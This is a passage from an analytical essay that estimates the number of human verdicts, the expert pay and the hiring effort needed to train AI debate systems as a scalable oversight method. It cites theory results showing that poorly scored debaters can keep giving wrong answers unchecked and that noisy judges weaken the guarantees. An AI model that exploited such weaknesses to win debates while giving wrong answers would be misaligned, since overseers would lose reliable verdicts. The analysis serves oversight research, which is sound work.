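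So 100,000 rounds is plausible, but this doesn't mean 100,000 human verdicts would be enough. In every round, the player uses a procedure to find the best argument against everything the opponent has done so far, and the theory counts this as a single step. Finding that argument requires knowing how the judge would respond to arguments nobody has made. A learned judge could provide those responses, but without one, people would have to give a huge number of extra verdicts.

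Most of the 2^1000 possible arguments are gibberish. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) shows that if a small group of r arguments always scores better than the rest, players can find that group, and the number of rounds they need grows as r³ log r instead of with the number of possible arguments. Ignoring constants again, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 20,000 rounds for five good arguments and 460 million for 100. These figures are for a stricter kind of regret, so they aren't directly comparable with the 69,000 rounds above, but the group has to be very small for the result to help.

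Both papers assume that the debaters don't have to learn what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its debaters get one verdict on each new question and must infer the judge's rules from these verdicts. The number of signals needed then depends heavily on how the developer scores the debaters.

In one example, Alice repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question and supports her answer with one of two arguments. The strong argument always leads the judge to the correct answer, while the verdict on the weak one depends on Bob's reply. If the developer asks only that Bob minimize his losses in the worst case, Bob can meet this standard without ever objecting, because in the worst case Alice always has an unbeatable argument and he loses whatever he does. Alice has a one in four chance of starting with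 the wrong answer and the weak argument. If she does, and Bob never objects, she keeps winning and has no reason to change. The average is therefore at least 25,000 wrong answers over 100,000 debates. If the developer instead counts only the debates Bob could have won, Bob always objects, and Alice gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

Better scoring doesn't always solve the problem. In another example, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time no matter how long they train, while debaters who cooperate to learn the right answers make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues built these examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't infer from them how often it would happen in practice.

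Wrong verdicts can also do more damage than in ordinary learning. If cooperating debaters need d mistakes to learn a task from perfect verdicts, Lechner and colleagues guarantee that they make at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average when k verdicts are wrong. For some tasks, every method makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to k × d. If 5% of 100,000 verdicts are wrong, the limit is 80,000 mistakes even when d is 1, so the guarantee is very weak. If three judges each made independent mistakes at that rate, the majority would be wrong in only about 725 debates, and the limit would fall to 11,600.

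This supports using three judges per debate, which would take 50,000 extra hours. The earlier case for one judge assumed that mistakes are random and cancel out on average, while this limit also covers mistakes that fall where they do the most harm. Real mistakes are probably somewhere between the two.

The number of signals may also have no fixed limit. UK AISI's safety case for debate relies on continuing to train the system while it is in use, so the developer would need to keep paying for new verdicts or checks.

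### What would the experts cost?

Developers often hire experts through companies such as Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI systems. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* puts average pay at Mercor at $111 an hour, with finance experts earning $60 to $180. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives a much lower average of $31 an hour for AI trainers in general in early 2026. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour at the lowest-paying company to $300 at the highest.

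At $111 an hour, having people judge all 100,000 debates would cost about $2.8 million. Amplification would cost $10.2 million with 11 calls per signal, and about $1 billion if people handled every question. The learned judge would cost about $305,000 and the human predictor $194,000.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $2.8 million for debate equals about 40 minutes of spending. A large developer could easily afford any of these schemes except the one that uses people at every question.

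Finding the experts could be harder. Mercor pays out $4 million a day, which at $95 to $111 an hour buys 36,000 to 42,000 hours of work. That would be enough to judge all the debates in less than a day, but the hours are spread across hundreds of professions. If 1% of the hours came from suitable economists, judging the debates would take 60 to 70 days, amplification with 11 calls would take seven to eight months, and collecting the verdicts for the learned judge would take about a week. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply.

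Most of these experts seem to work part-time. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI systems, reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week. Together with the daily payments, this suggests that they average eight to ten hours a week. At nine hours a week, judging all the debates within ten weeks would take about 280 economists.

Fifteen minutes may also be too optimistic given how long experts spend on each item. The contractors in the Chinese article spent several hours per task writing a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of scoring criteria. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering expert questions for OpenAI, spending about two hours on each question. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly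 gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per training task. That would buy about 2 to 18 hours of work at $111 an hour, but the price also has to cover engineering and the seller's profit.

These figures are for creating training material, which should take longer than choosing the winner of a debate. But if an economist had to check sources and needed two hours per verdict, judging every debate would take 200,000 hours, more than twice as long as amplification with five-minute calls. Checking sources might also make those calls longer.

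The developer also has to make sure that the judgments come from experts. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint (*Job seekers find a new source of income*) that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. Barber and Denain's interviewees found managing experts and checking their work harder than finding them. If a second economist also judged one in ten debates, the total judging time would rise from 25,000 hours to 27,500.
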